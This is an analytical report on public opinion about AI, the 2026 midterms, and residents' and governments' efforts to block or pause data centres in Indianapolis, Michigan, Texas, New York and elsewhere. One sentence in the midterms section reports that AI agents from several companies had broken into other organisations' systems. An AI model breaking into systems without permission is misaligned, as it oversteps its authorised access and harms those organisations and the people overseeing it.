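The polls about bans, concern and buildings measure different things, so a sensible person could give answers that seem to conflict. A nurse might use a chatbot at work every day and oppose any ban on it. She might also be more concerned than excited about AI, because her daughter is looking for a first office job, and not want dozens of diesel generators behind the local school. To answer a question about a ban, she has to weigh a policy, including what she would lose. To answer one about concern, she only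 has to report her general mood. If the building were nearby, she would bear the noise and the higher bills, while most of the benefits would go to people elsewhere. Of these opinions, only her objection to the building is likely to bring her to a planning meeting.

### Outside the United States

Evidence from other countries is much more limited, and some of it shows opinion of AI improving. Worldwide, the share of people expecting AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford University data in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. In the United States, YouGov found that the share of people with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

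The Stanford data don't contradict The Economist's claim about the West, because a worldwide average can hide very different trends. Britain seems to be moving in the American direction. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern there after a series of public warnings about AI's risks. But worry is the mildest attitude pollsters measure, and its growth in Britain doesn't establish that 40% of European voters would ban AI from most workplaces. The Ukrainian version of the claim would need a survey that used the same question in several Western countries, and the American poll that best fits the number covers only one.

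### Issue salience

Issue salience is how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. It can be low even when most voters agree. For example, most people oppose littering, but few would vote against their party over it.

Very few voters considered AI a top issue in the middle of 2026. In an Echelon Insights poll, 1% of likely voters named AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3% ranked it second. The combined share for cost of living was 46%. In The Argument's poll from the same month, 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues.

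That poll also found that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought so without ranking AI as a top issue. Only about 2% of voters, then, both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, close to the 6% of all voters who ranked AI as a top issue. Rounding makes the comparison rough, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether someone treated it as a political priority. Some of these people may not have thought about the question before the pollster asked it. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people who see no effect on their own lives.

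The Ukrainian summary of The Economist gives no source for the ranking of 29th among 39 issues, but the same ranking appears in Gizmodo's *Americans recognize AI as a wealth inequality machine, pollsters find*. It probably comes from an online survey of 6,594 people that Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, ran in March. Several of the questions Gizmodo describes match that survey. In both, for example, nearly four in five people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing jobs to AI.

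Although AI ranked only 29th, Gizmodo adds that it had gained more importance over the past year than any other issue and had overtaken guns, abortion and climate change for most voters. According to the Ukrainian summary, The Economist did not yet regard AI as decisive in national elections because it hadn't caused mass layoffs. The summary also mentions experts who forecast a strong populist reaction once AI begins to take people's jobs.

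Such rankings may understate how much AI affects votes. Someone who is angry that a data centre has raised their electricity bill would probably name the cost of living as their main issue, and someone who fears for their job would name jobs and the economy, so neither would be counted as an AI voter. National samples also combine people who live beside a proposed site with people who have never seen one. The share would presumably be much higher in a town considering a large project, but even 6% of the 3,000 votes in a council election is 180 people, enough to change a close result.

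An issue can change votes only if the candidates also differ on it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage on AI, and in NBC's March poll voters trusted neither party to handle it. So a voter who cares most about AI has no obvious way to vote on it in a congressional election. Local elections can be simpler, because one candidate may support a particular data centre while the other opposes it.

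How much voters care about an issue can also change quickly. Jain compares AI with abortion: polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but little in them suggested how badly Republicans would suffer in 2022 after the Supreme Court ended it. Some of the news after June could have had a similar, smaller effect. By October, as Hendrix recounts, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and some industry leaders wanted to moderate the pace of development. The March and June rankings predate this news, so they are a poor guide to how much AI mattered in November.

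### The November midterms

Candidates acted as if the issue could lose them votes. A memo leaked in August showed that Republicans feared the reaction against data centres in Ohio, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Are Terrified of the Backlash Against AI*.

In 2025 Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, praised a $20bn Amazon plan as the largest private investment in the state's history. In 2026, facing a Republican opponent who campaigned on halting data-centre development, Shapiro ordered strict new requirements for developers and attacked "predatory" ones. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor ran advertisements against his Democratic opponent for suggesting that the state could become a world centre for AI data. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which describes both races, treats the Wisconsin advertisements as a sign of division in President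 Trump's pro-AI coalition.

The election is hard to read as a contest between a pro-AI party and an anti-AI party, because Republicans attacked from the anti-data-centre side in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, while the Democrat did so in Texas. These cases also show that politicians changed their behaviour before anyone had voted. A governor who fears losing a few thousand votes may adopt restrictions even if the issue turns out to have moved hardly any.

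Democrats won the midterms by a wide margin. In the best-known victory for a critic of data centres, Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott, the long-serving Republican governor of Texas, after promising to pause data-centre development until lawmakers added protections for residents. *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem* (Herrera, 2026) presents the national result as a mandate to slow these projects.

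It is hard to tell from candidate elections whether people vote on AI. On the same day, the Republican Ken Paxton lost the Texas Senate race, which suggests that Hinojosa benefited from a broad swing to the Democrats. That swing had many possible causes besides AI. In Echelon's June poll, Democrats already led by 50% to 44% in voting intentions for Congress, 59% of voters disapproved of Trump's performance as president, and 61% thought the economy was getting worse. To isolate the effect of the promised pause, an analyst would need to compare Hinojosa's results with those of similar Texas Democrats who had said nothing about data centres, preferably county by county.

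Someone voting for a governor is also choosing a party and a position on taxes, schools and abortion, but a ballot measure can be limited to one subject. Opponents won nearly all the local votes on data centres themselves.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, was more cautious in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), concluding that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The June polls gave reason to expect this, since few people ranked AI as a top issue and voters saw little difference between the parties on it.

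The AI industry's political spending doesn't seem to have had much effect either. According to Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well. But wins and losses are weak evidence of what the spending achieved, because groups choose which candidates to support, and many candidates who lost in 2026 would have lost anyway.

It is also hard to decide which spending counts as AI money. Herrera reports that Elon Musk spent more than $200m supporting Paxton. Musk's companies run some of the world's largest AI data centres, but he also makes cars and rockets and has strong opinions on many other subjects. It would be misleading either to count the whole sum as AI spending or to leave it out without comment.

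Even so, Transformer thought the election had made strong AI legislation much more likely. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Newsweek's *would you accept a weaker economy to keep AI in check* (2026) attributes a $3tn fall in share prices after the vote to investors' fears that Democrats would restrict data centres. Other factors may also have contributed to the fall, and Congress may never impose such restrictions.

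AI legislation may have become more likely even if the issue decided few races. The elections changed who controls the committees that hold hearings and draft bills. Members of Congress who see that large majorities want safety standards, and that the issue is gaining importance faster than any other, also have a reason to act before voters start to punish inaction.

Trump is the main obstacle to a federal law. He rejected calls for a slowdown in September, Hendrix reports, and a bill would need either his signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The law professor Aziz Huq argues in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) that the midterms revealed real anger about AI, but that federal action is blocked for now and states and localities can act in the meantime. Trump may have some reason to compromise, since 67% of adults disapproved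 of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. But he can't run for another term, and so few people rank AI as their top issue that the pressure on him is limited. For now, public opposition is therefore more likely to affect the AI buildout through governors, state legislatures and local councils than through a new federal law.

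## How do residents stop a data centre?

Residents have the most influence over a data centre before construction starts, while the developer still needs permission from locally elected officials. Those officials seldom have to vote no, because the developer often withdraws when opponents make a defeat look likely.

### From land option to construction

A developer first has to secure land, often by buying an option, the right to purchase a site later at an agreed price. Neighbours may know nothing about it. In Morgan County, Indiana, Google worked mainly through a shell company called Woodland Caribou, and the head of the local economic development corporation knew of the project by early 2024, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *The billion-dollar neighbor coming to Morgan County*. Opponents who suspect something can request public records, but they have no decision to contest yet.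 Delay also does the developer little harm at this stage, because it can extend the option or choose another site.

The land then needs the right zoning. If it lies outside the town that would supply its water, the developer may first have to ask the town to annex it. For a rezoning, a planning commission usually holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and an elected council or board decides. Opponents have the most influence at this stage. They can fill the hearings, hire a lawyer to examine the developer's promises, and remind council members of the next election. In San Marcos, Texas, the Mayberry project needed a supermajority on the city council, and in August 2025 it did not get one. A refusal can also delay another attempt. In Indianapolis, nobody can apply to rezone the same land for a year.

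Some projects need a special use permit, which allows one particular project without changing the zoning. Opponents can sometimes get a permit overturned after a council grants it. The town council of Warrenton, Virginia, granted Amazon a permit by four votes to three in February 2023. Opponents sued for public records, and in November 2024 all four members who had voted yes lost their seats. Gutierrez writes that the new council reversed the approval and a state court later ruled the permit illegal.

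A city or county body must often approve tax incentives separately. Opponents can fight them at that hearing, but a refusal only makes the project more expensive.

The utility and its state regulator control the grid connection. WXYZ (2026) reports that Michigan's Public Service Commission approved a contract by DTE, a utility, for a data centre in Saline Township. Residents can also take their objections to regulators, but most utility commissioners don't depend on one township's votes, and they mainly consider costs and reliability.

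State agencies usually issue air and water permits, sometimes very late. In November 2025 more than a hundred people in Fort Wayne, Indiana, gathered to oppose Google's request for extra emergency diesel generators. By then the data centre was well into construction, according to WFYI's *Fort Wayne residents are getting a Google data center* (2025). Opponents may win limits on pollution at that point, but they are unlikely to stop construction.

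Delay becomes expensive once the developer has paid for power and equipment. By February 2026 the developers in Saline had given DTE a non-refundable deposit of $40m, and orders for specialised equipment had reached $2bn, their lawyer told a court, according to Planet Detroit, a local news site. If they financed that equipment at 8% a year, each month of delay would cost about $13m in interest. Among tenants, the three largest hyperscalers have signed leases worth $379bn that have not yet begun, on the assumption that particular sites will open on schedule, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*.

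### How 46 projects failed or stalled

Gutierrez's list of 46 projects gives some idea of which steps matter most. To qualify, a project needed a hyperscaler or AI company behind it, or a stated AI purpose. If the developer had disclosed the planned load, it had to be at least 100 megawatts. Gutierrez left out projects that failed over a grid connection or financing, even if residents had protested. But he kept projects whose developers gave a business reason if he judged the opposition decisive. Another researcher could reasonably judge some of these cases differently.

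He sorted the projects by outcome:

| Outcome | Projects |
|---|---|
| Developer withdrew before a formal vote | 20 |
| Stalled by a moratorium, court order, election or unresolved rezoning | 14 |
| Local authority formally refused | 7 |
| Developer withdrew and revised the proposal | 3 |
| Local authority changed its zoning rules to ban data centres | 3 |

The rows add up to 47 rather than 46, so the study seems to have counted one project twice. Virginia accounts for 11 of the 46, Indiana for seven and Texas for five. Developers could still build the 14 stalled projects. Because the study lists only failed and stalled projects, it can't show how often residents win.

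Gutierrez also describes six ways opposition works: informal organising, changes to zoning rules, formal refusals, moratoria that lead a developer to withdraw, rejection by a state agency, and court rulings or the defeat of supportive officials. Most disputes involve several of these, and rejection by a state agency is the rarest. Usually, residents organise and the developer gives up before the vote.

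Opposition can sometimes stop a project before it reaches a public hearing. Near Buckeye, Arizona, a company called Tract applied to build a $14bn data-centre project on county land. Planners in two neighbouring cities wrote formal letters opposing it, saying that it didn't suit the area and conflicted with the cities' general plans. Neither city could veto the project, but a citizens' campaign was also growing, and Tract withdrew all four of its applications in April 2024, before any public hearing.

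### Project Flo, hearing by hearing

Project Flo was Google's plan for a data-centre campus in Franklin Township, on the south-eastern side of Indianapolis. Its shell company, Deep Meadow Ventures, proposed a site of 15 parcels covering 467.66 acres, according to a staff report by the city's Department of Metropolitan Development (2025). Most of the land was farmland, according to local coverage. About 150 people came to the first public meeting, according to IBJ's *Developer seeking to build large-scale Indianapolis data center*.

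The request went first to a hearing examiner, an official who considers zoning cases before the city's development commission does. On 26 June 2025 she recommended approval, although dozens of residents had come to oppose it. Mirror Indy (2025) reported that she told them neighbours could have input but could not decide what happened on land they didn't own. Filler (2025), one of the organisers, told supporters that the residents' appeal had sent the case to another hearing.

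A resident's request for public records revealed Google's name on 1 July. A city planner had released a list of questions with the developer's answers, one of which mentioned "the Google team". WFYI's *Previously unnamed company behind proposed Indy data center named in new documents* (2025) reported that, according to the same document, the site might need 2 to 3 million gallons of water on a day of maximum demand. Axios' *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025) later gave this peak as the amount needed every day, which made the project's water use seem higher than the document indicated.

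The commission was due to vote on 16 July but postponed the hearing until 20 August, which gave opponents five more weeks to organise. Google filed 14 pages of commitments during the delay. It promised to pay for any upgrades to the grid, sewers and water system that the data centre required. It also promised to clean up contaminated water nearby, but only if someone proved "beyond a reasonable doubt" that unlawful activity on the site had caused it. An environmental lawyer hired by the residents pointed out that this standard belongs in criminal trials. He also noticed that the promise on electricity didn't cover the cost of generating extra power, Mirror Indy (2025) reported.

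On 20 August the commission voted 8–1 in favour. The local Republican councillor, Michael-Paul Hart, argued that two manufacturers had recently brought 500 jobs to the township on much less land, while Google would bring about 50. His figure for Google was fair for the first building, but the company estimated 200 to 350 jobs for the finished campus. City staff recommended cutting the project's property tax for ten years. A week before the vote on the land, a lawyer from the firm that represented Google had drafted the resolution for that tax cut (Metropolitan Development Commission, 2025).

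By then Google had won at both stages. But a councillor in Indianapolis can "call down" a rezoning, which forces the full City-County Council to vote on it in public. The council scheduled the vote for 22 September, and hundreds of people filled the chamber and two overflow rooms. A majority of councillors had already said they opposed the project. Minutes before the vote, Google's lawyer announced that the company was withdrawing. One opponent told WRTV that the campaign had been a full-time unpaid job for six months.

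Google had a reason to withdraw before the council voted. It could reapply for the same land after three months, whereas a refusal would have made it wait a year. In April 2025, officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5–2 not to let Balico withdraw its application for a data centre and gas plant, then refused the rezoning by 6–1.

### A different result in the same city

Before the vote on Project Flo, councillor Josh Bain told Mirror Indy (2025) that he would consider a data centre in his own district, Decatur Township. Sabey, a Seattle developer, already wanted to build a 250-megawatt campus on 130 acres there. About 90 residents protested on the day of the decision, but the commission approved the project by a large majority in March 2026.

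Sabey's site already had industrial zoning because the city had rezoned it about five years earlier, with residents' support, to attract light industry. Sabey therefore asked only for variances, which are exceptions to the rules for a particular site, and these didn't automatically go to the council. Bain could not call down the decision, according to Indiana Public Radio's *Indianapolis approves plan to build $4B data center in Decatur Township*, so the council vote that had worried Google was never a threat to Sabey. Sabey also had more visible local support than Google, since building unions turned out for it in large numbers.

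Indianapolis has since drafted rules that would close this route. They would require a full rezoning and a public hearing for every data centre, along with noise limits and minimum distances from schools and churches, according to Axios' *No more delays for Indy's data center rules* (2026).

### Why Saline could not refuse

In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 people, to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data centre backed by Oracle and OpenAI. Local officials opposed the project much more firmly than Indianapolis officials had opposed Google's. The planning commission voted 5–2 against it in August, and the township board refused the rezoning 4–1 on 10 September.

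Two days later, the developer and the landowners sued, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning. This means unreasonably keeping out a legitimate use of land, which they said Michigan's constitution forbids. Saline had no industrial areas, so it couldn't argue that the data centre belonged elsewhere in the township. A lawyer acting for its insurer warned that such a claim is hard to disprove "unless there's a severe impact on your infrastructure", Planet Detroit reported. The township's own lawyer mentioned a recent zoning case in which another Michigan township had to pay $50m. For Saline, that would be about $22,000 per resident.

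On 1 October the board agreed to settle, and a court entered the agreement as a consent judgment two weeks later. Related Digital promised $8m for fire services, $4m to preserve farmland and $2m for a community fund. It also accepted a noise limit of 55 decibels and agreed not to use water for cooling. The township's lawyer told Planet Detroit (2025) that the settlement was "the lesser of two evils". The payments equal 0.2% of the project's reported cost of $7bn, and at least one resident thought the township should have demanded far more.

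Residents kept trying to stop the data centre after the settlement. In January 2026 the board changed its zoning map to show the site as industrial, then changed it back two weeks later. The reversal made no difference to the developer, because the consent judgment already allowed the data centre, but it removed the rezoning that residents had hoped to challenge in a referendum, as ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026) explains. In February a judge refused to let a resident join the lawsuit, partly because she had applied months after the settlement. The developers' lawyer had argued that reopening the settlement would harm everyone who had spent money relying on it.

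Lichtenberg writes that Saline's residents voted against the data centre, but only the township board did. The board's opposition made little difference because the township faced a lawsuit that it might lose and could not afford to lose. Indianapolis did not have to risk such a lawsuit over Project Flo, because Google withdrew before the council could reject the project. A larger place that has already set aside industrial land would also find an exclusionary zoning claim easier to defend against.

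### Local moratoria

A moratorium stops new approvals for a limited time and spares officials from fighting each project separately. Davis and Olson (2026) report in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* that American local governments passed 173 in June 2026, up from eight in June 2025. By the end of October the total was above 300. New York has also imposed a statewide halt.

Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* says that a local moratorium generally has to serve a valid public purpose, such as protecting health or assessing infrastructure, and avoid discriminating in what it covers. State law may also limit how long it lasts.

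Counts of moratoria vary widely. Davis and Olson's figures come from Michael Bommarito, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's centre for legal informatics. His April survey, *Moratorium Nation* (2026), listed 222 measures, but these included halts on solar farms, wind farms, batteries and cryptocurrency mining. Only 148 were in force, because some had expired and others were proposals. S&P Global reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center identified 54 local moratoria on data centres at the end of July. That is less than a third of the number in Bommarito's data for June alone, so the two must be using very different rules or sources. The sharp rise in 2026 is much more certain than the total.

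Most of these moratoria have little effect on projects already planned. In October the research firm SemiAnalysis checked them project by project and found about 21 GW of planned data centres in areas with a moratorium. It expected delays to only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, or 11%, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The audit excludes a pause in Texas. SemiAnalysis concluded that moratoria tend to cover the wrong site, permit or period. For example, a developer may already have its approvals, or may not need the next one until the halt has ended.

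An audit of known projects misses those that developers never proposed because a county had barred them. Moratoria also give officials time to write permanent rules. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that moratoria work only if officials use the time to gather data and make projects more transparent. Otherwise, officials will face the same proposals when the moratorium ends, with no better way to judge them.

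### Elections and ballot measures

Voters can also remove the officials who approve a data centre, as they did in Warrenton. In Festus, Missouri, councillors lost their seats over a data centre dispute. In November 2026 residents of Piqua, Ohio, recalled their mayor and two city commissioners, who had supported a Meta data centre of up to 1.4 GW. Removing officials doesn't cancel approvals they have already given, and a new council that tries to revoke a valid permit may end up in court. The removals may mainly affect officials elsewhere who have yet to vote on a data centre.

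Ballot measures let residents decide directly. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November 2026, Political Wire reports in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 37 of the 38 local contests with complete results tracked by the polling firm Redbud Consulting, Herrera reports. At least 14 of the places that approved bans or other restrictions were in Ohio. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win.

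Opponents won 37 of the 38 votes, but a national vote would probably be closer. Most of these questions reach a ballot only if residents organise, so the votes take place where opposition is already strong. Still, the results show that most voters in these towns shared the opposition voiced at planning meetings.

### Counting the opposition groups

Fortune (2026) reports that the number of active groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 by the end of March 2026. The figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the company 10a Labs that tracks disputes over data centres. Its free summary, *Q1 2026* (2026), says the groups span 49 states and petitions gathered nearly as many signatures in the first three months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025. Data Center Watch sells the detailed report, and the free summary doesn't define a group or explain when one counts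 as active.

Those definitions matter because a dispute can involve many groups or none. At least six organisations fought the Mayberry project in San Marcos, including several established groups that work to protect rivers and springs. Opponents in Monroe County, Georgia, had no formal organisation. They used a local Facebook group, yard signs, a newspaper column and meetings at a restaurant, and the county board still rejected the rezoning 5–0.

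Data Center Watch also says that statewide and national organisations have been joining local residents. If its count includes them, part of the increase comes from existing groups taking up a new cause. Data Center Watch may also be finding more groups because its searches have improved. But these effects would have to be very large to explain a doubling in three months, and the growth in petition signatures also suggests that opposition is rising.

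### How developers respond

Some developers sue, as Related Digital did in Saline. By August 2026 AI companies were suing over local refusals, and some had succeeded, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A lawsuit works best against a small place that can't afford to lose, but it takes time and confirms residents' suspicion that the company will ignore them. State politicians can also help developers. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* reports that some states now require local governments to process applications faster and limit the reasons they can give for refusing.

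Other developers redesign the project or offer more money. Related Digital gave up evaporative cooling in Saline, but only after it sued. San Marcos rejected Mayberry despite stricter promises on water, and within two months it restricted the use of drinking water for cooling. Gutierrez argues that such offers fail because they come too late. In every case he studied that reached formal permitting, the opponents had formed a coalition and settled on their main argument before the first hearing. He recommends that developers identify themselves early and design local benefits before they apply.

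That advice is plausible, but his list has no successful projects to test it against, and Carbon Direct's clients might pay for this kind of help. Sabey's success in Indianapolis suggests that it is easier to choose land where the council doesn't get a vote.

The remaining option is to build somewhere else. After Tract withdrew near Buckeye, it proposed another project in the Phoenix area. Oracle's executives told investors in September 2026 that they had backup options and didn't assume every site would be ready on time. Google was already building in Fort Wayne when it gave up on Franklin Township, and its project in Morgan County had been under discussion for more than a year. A company with several sites under way can drop one without starting again, but a smaller developer with most of its money in a single site has much more reason to fight for it.

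## What happens when a government halts approvals?

A developer that loses a vote in one county can apply in the next. A statewide halt prevents this, because the state controls approvals that nearly every large site needs, such as a grid connection or an air permit. The halt also delays projects that no neighbour has opposed. The developer can still go to another state, but it would need new land, new local permits and a new place in the queue for power.

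A halt is usually less final than a refusal. It can end on a fixed date, when officials finish a review, or when a new governor drops it. How much it slows the AI buildout depends on how many projects were about to need the approval and how long they have to wait. Texas is the largest American test so far. About 300 projects there faced an audit, but only 17 had just one step left before receiving power in 2026.

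### The Texas order

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's electricity regulator, the Public Utility Commission, and its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit data centres seeking a grid connection before letting any more proceed.

Developers had asked ERCOT to connect about 474 GW of new demand, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centres made up around 90% of it, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Governor Abbott said he ordered the audit because some data centres had not answered an earlier survey about their water and power use, Cobler reports in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026).

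Abbott was also running for re-election. In 2025 he had called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development. *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 a Fox News poll had him only one point ahead of his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, in a state that had not elected a Democratic governor for more than 35 years. *Hinojosa urges Gov. Abbott to pause new data centers until lawmakers act* (FOX 26 Houston, 2026) reports that ten days before the order, Hinojosa had called for a moratorium until lawmakers could write statewide rules.

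### Which projects the pause covered

The first reports suggested that the audit would cover nearly 2,000 projects. Eleven days later, ERCOT officials put the number at 250 to 300, most of them data centres (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). These were the projects in "Batch Zero", the first group that ERCOT planned to study together instead of one at a time. Their requests totalled about 200 GW. The other 1,500 or so projects in the queue would have waited for a later study anyway.

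The effect on a project depended on its size, its use and where its power came from:

| Project | Effect of the August order |
|---|---|
| Data centre or cryptocurrency site of at least 75 MW, still waiting for ERCOT's permission to draw power | Paused until ERCOT had checked it |
| Data centre or cryptocurrency site of 25 to 75 MW | Could connect, but ERCOT wanted information from it |
| Other large user, such as a factory | Could connect |
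| Data centre under construction with ERCOT's approval to connect | Exempt |
| Data centre with its own power and no grid connection | Exempt |
| Data centre in a part of Texas outside ERCOT's grid | Exempt |

Texas Public Radio's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists the last three exemptions. The size limits come from an ERCOT presentation (2026), which counted 157 projects of 25 to 75 MW in April, with a combined demand of nearly 8.8 GW.

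Developers could also keep buying land, applying for zoning and building, so Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, concluded that the order was not a moratorium on data-centre development. Cobler called it a moratorium on approvals, which is also accurate, since a developer who finished a large data centre might not be able to switch it on.

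### How much time developers lost

ERCOT had already planned to check the Batch Zero projects. Abbott's order moved the checks to the front of the process and added some questions. Most of the projects were not about to connect, since ERCOT did not expect to finish studying the batch until April 2027. In August it left that date unchanged, though it said it did not yet know whether the audit would delay the study.

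The clearest losses fell on the 17 projects that needed only ERCOT's permission to draw power before the end of 2026. Their combined peak demand, forecast over five years, is 6.6 GW, or about 3% of the demand in Batch Zero. The pause kept less computing than that idle in 2026, because the figure is a five-year peak.

ERCOT planned to file its results on 10 December and discuss them with the commission on 17 December, which would make the longest wait about four and a half months. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of annual costs for a 1 GW site, a data centre with all its equipment installed would cost nearly $3bn over that time, excluding electricity, while earning nothing. This is an upper estimate for a site of that size, because few sites would have had every server in place on 3 August.

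ERCOT also tried to keep the pause from delaying projects due in 2027. Every large site needs a study of whether the grid will stay stable when it connects. ERCOT runs these studies four times a year and normally admits only projects it has already classified. Because the audit had delayed the classifications, ERCOT asked to admit projects provisionally. This affected six projects due to start in the first quarter of 2027 and up to 17 due in the second, with about 8.8 GW of demand in total. The commission allowed ERCOT to keep processing projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

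Some of the effects are harder to measure. Pillsbury advised developers to treat the audit as a condition for financing, customer contracts and construction schedules, so a lender might hold back money from a project that was still years from connecting. The audit also delayed ERCOT's long-term demand forecast. Gibson Dunn points out that this forecast influences which power lines companies build, so a late forecast could hold up a data centre long after the pause ends.

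### What the audit checks

For one of two reports it is preparing, ERCOT is checking whether each large project is as far along as its developer claims. Depending on the category a project applied under, the developer may have to show that it controls the land, has ordered equipment that takes at least 18 months to arrive, has signed a building contractor and has a confirmed customer. ERCOT can ask for purchase orders and contracts, and can inspect some sites due to start before April 2027. If a project fails the check or its developer does not respond, the project loses its place in Batch Zero and has to wait for a later study.

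Serious developers could benefit from these checks. Webb reports that officials thought only 65 GW of Batch Zero, about a third of the total, was most likely to be built by 2032. Every speculative request makes it harder for ERCOT to work out which power lines it needs. If the audit removes many speculative requests, the list of planned data centres will shrink much more than actual construction will.

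The other report covers the effects on communities, and developers have to disclose tax breaks, electricity and water use, cooling methods, measures against noise and light, and who owns the project. This would answer some of the complaints about secrecy. But Abbott's order required only disclosure and set no limits on a site's water use or noise. Adrian Shelley of the consumer group Public Citizen told Webb that the order was "another Band-Aid".

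By September, ERCOT was preparing to survey more than 400 sites (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). This number is probably larger because it includes the 25 to 75 MW projects.

### Off-grid sites and the September order

The August order gave developers another reason to generate their own power, which many already planned to do. Nearly half of the gas-fired capacity proposed in Texas would supply data centres directly, according to the American College of Environmental Lawyers. An off-grid site doesn't need ERCOT's approval, but its gas plant needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality.

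That commission went on granting permits in August. Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* reports that the commission rejected all requests to challenge three air permits for a large AI data centre and power plant near Amarillo. Public Citizen opposed the permits.

On 21 September Abbott told the environmental commission to issue no more permits to data-centre projects until they had completed the ERCOT audit and a separate audit of water use. He also proposed working with lawmakers to end financial incentives for data centres (Lee, 2026, *Abbott slaps halt on Texas data center permits*). This second order applied to air and water permits anywhere in Texas, including those for sites with their own power, so it covered much of what the first had left out.

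Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reports that permitting in Texas continued after Governor Abbott ordered a moratorium. Public Citizen and FracTracker, a group that maps energy projects, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order. A permitting action can be a minor step rather than a final approval, so the count doesn't establish that 35 data centres were approved.

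State policy was also mixed. At about the same time, the utility commission adopted milder rules for connecting large users than it had proposed in March. It dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026).

### Texas after the election

Foxhall (2026) reports in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* that the environmental commission had resumed reviewing data-centre permits by two weeks after Abbott's defeat on 3 November. The freeze on those permits therefore lasted eight weeks at most and ended while Abbott was still governor.

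*Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026), from the small local news site Focal News, says that ERCOT had completed its audit by then and that the commission had already approved a major permit for SpaceX. ERCOT's timetable scheduled both reports for 10 December. ERCOT may have finished the checks early, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 300 projects failed them until it files the reports.

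Focal News also reports that Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. If the moratorium lasts only until lawmakers agree on rules, as she proposed in July, it could be short, because the Texas legislature's regular session begins in January and lasts 140 days. But lawmakers might not agree in that time, and the legislature would not normally meet again until 2029.

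Hinojosa may also find a halt harder to enforce than Abbott did. Texas governors appoint utility and environmental commissioners to staggered six-year terms, so she will start with those Abbott chose. They complied with his orders, at least formally, but may be less willing to comply with hers.

Uncertainty about the rules may matter more to developers than the months already lost. In less than six months Texas paused connections, froze environmental permits, unfroze them and elected a governor who wants another halt. A company planning a site that takes two years to build can't know which rules will apply when the site is ready. Texas had 335 operating data centres and at least 248 planned ones when the pause began, by the Texas Tribune's count, so few developers can ignore the state.

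### New York

Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, signed Executive Order No. 62 less than a month before Abbott acted. It was the first statewide moratorium on new large data centres, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, links to coverage that describes the halt as year-long. It treats the halt as a way to give officials time to write rules before more projects arrive.

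New York's halt applies to new hyperscale projects, whereas the Texas pause affected sites where developers had already paid for most of the work. Stopping a project early costs its developer less and leaves more time to find another site. As with local moratoria, part of the effect of an early halt can't be measured, because nobody can count the projects that companies never propose.

A governor can issue an executive order quickly because the legislature doesn't have to pass anything. But the order works mainly by directing state agencies, and the same governor or a successor can withdraw it. A moratorium set by statute is harder to pass and to undo.

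### Maine

Earlier in 2026, Maine's legislature passed a bill to halt approvals for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027, while a council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in April. She said she would have accepted a moratorium that exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that lost many jobs when the mill closed. Supporters could not get the two-thirds majority needed to override her veto.

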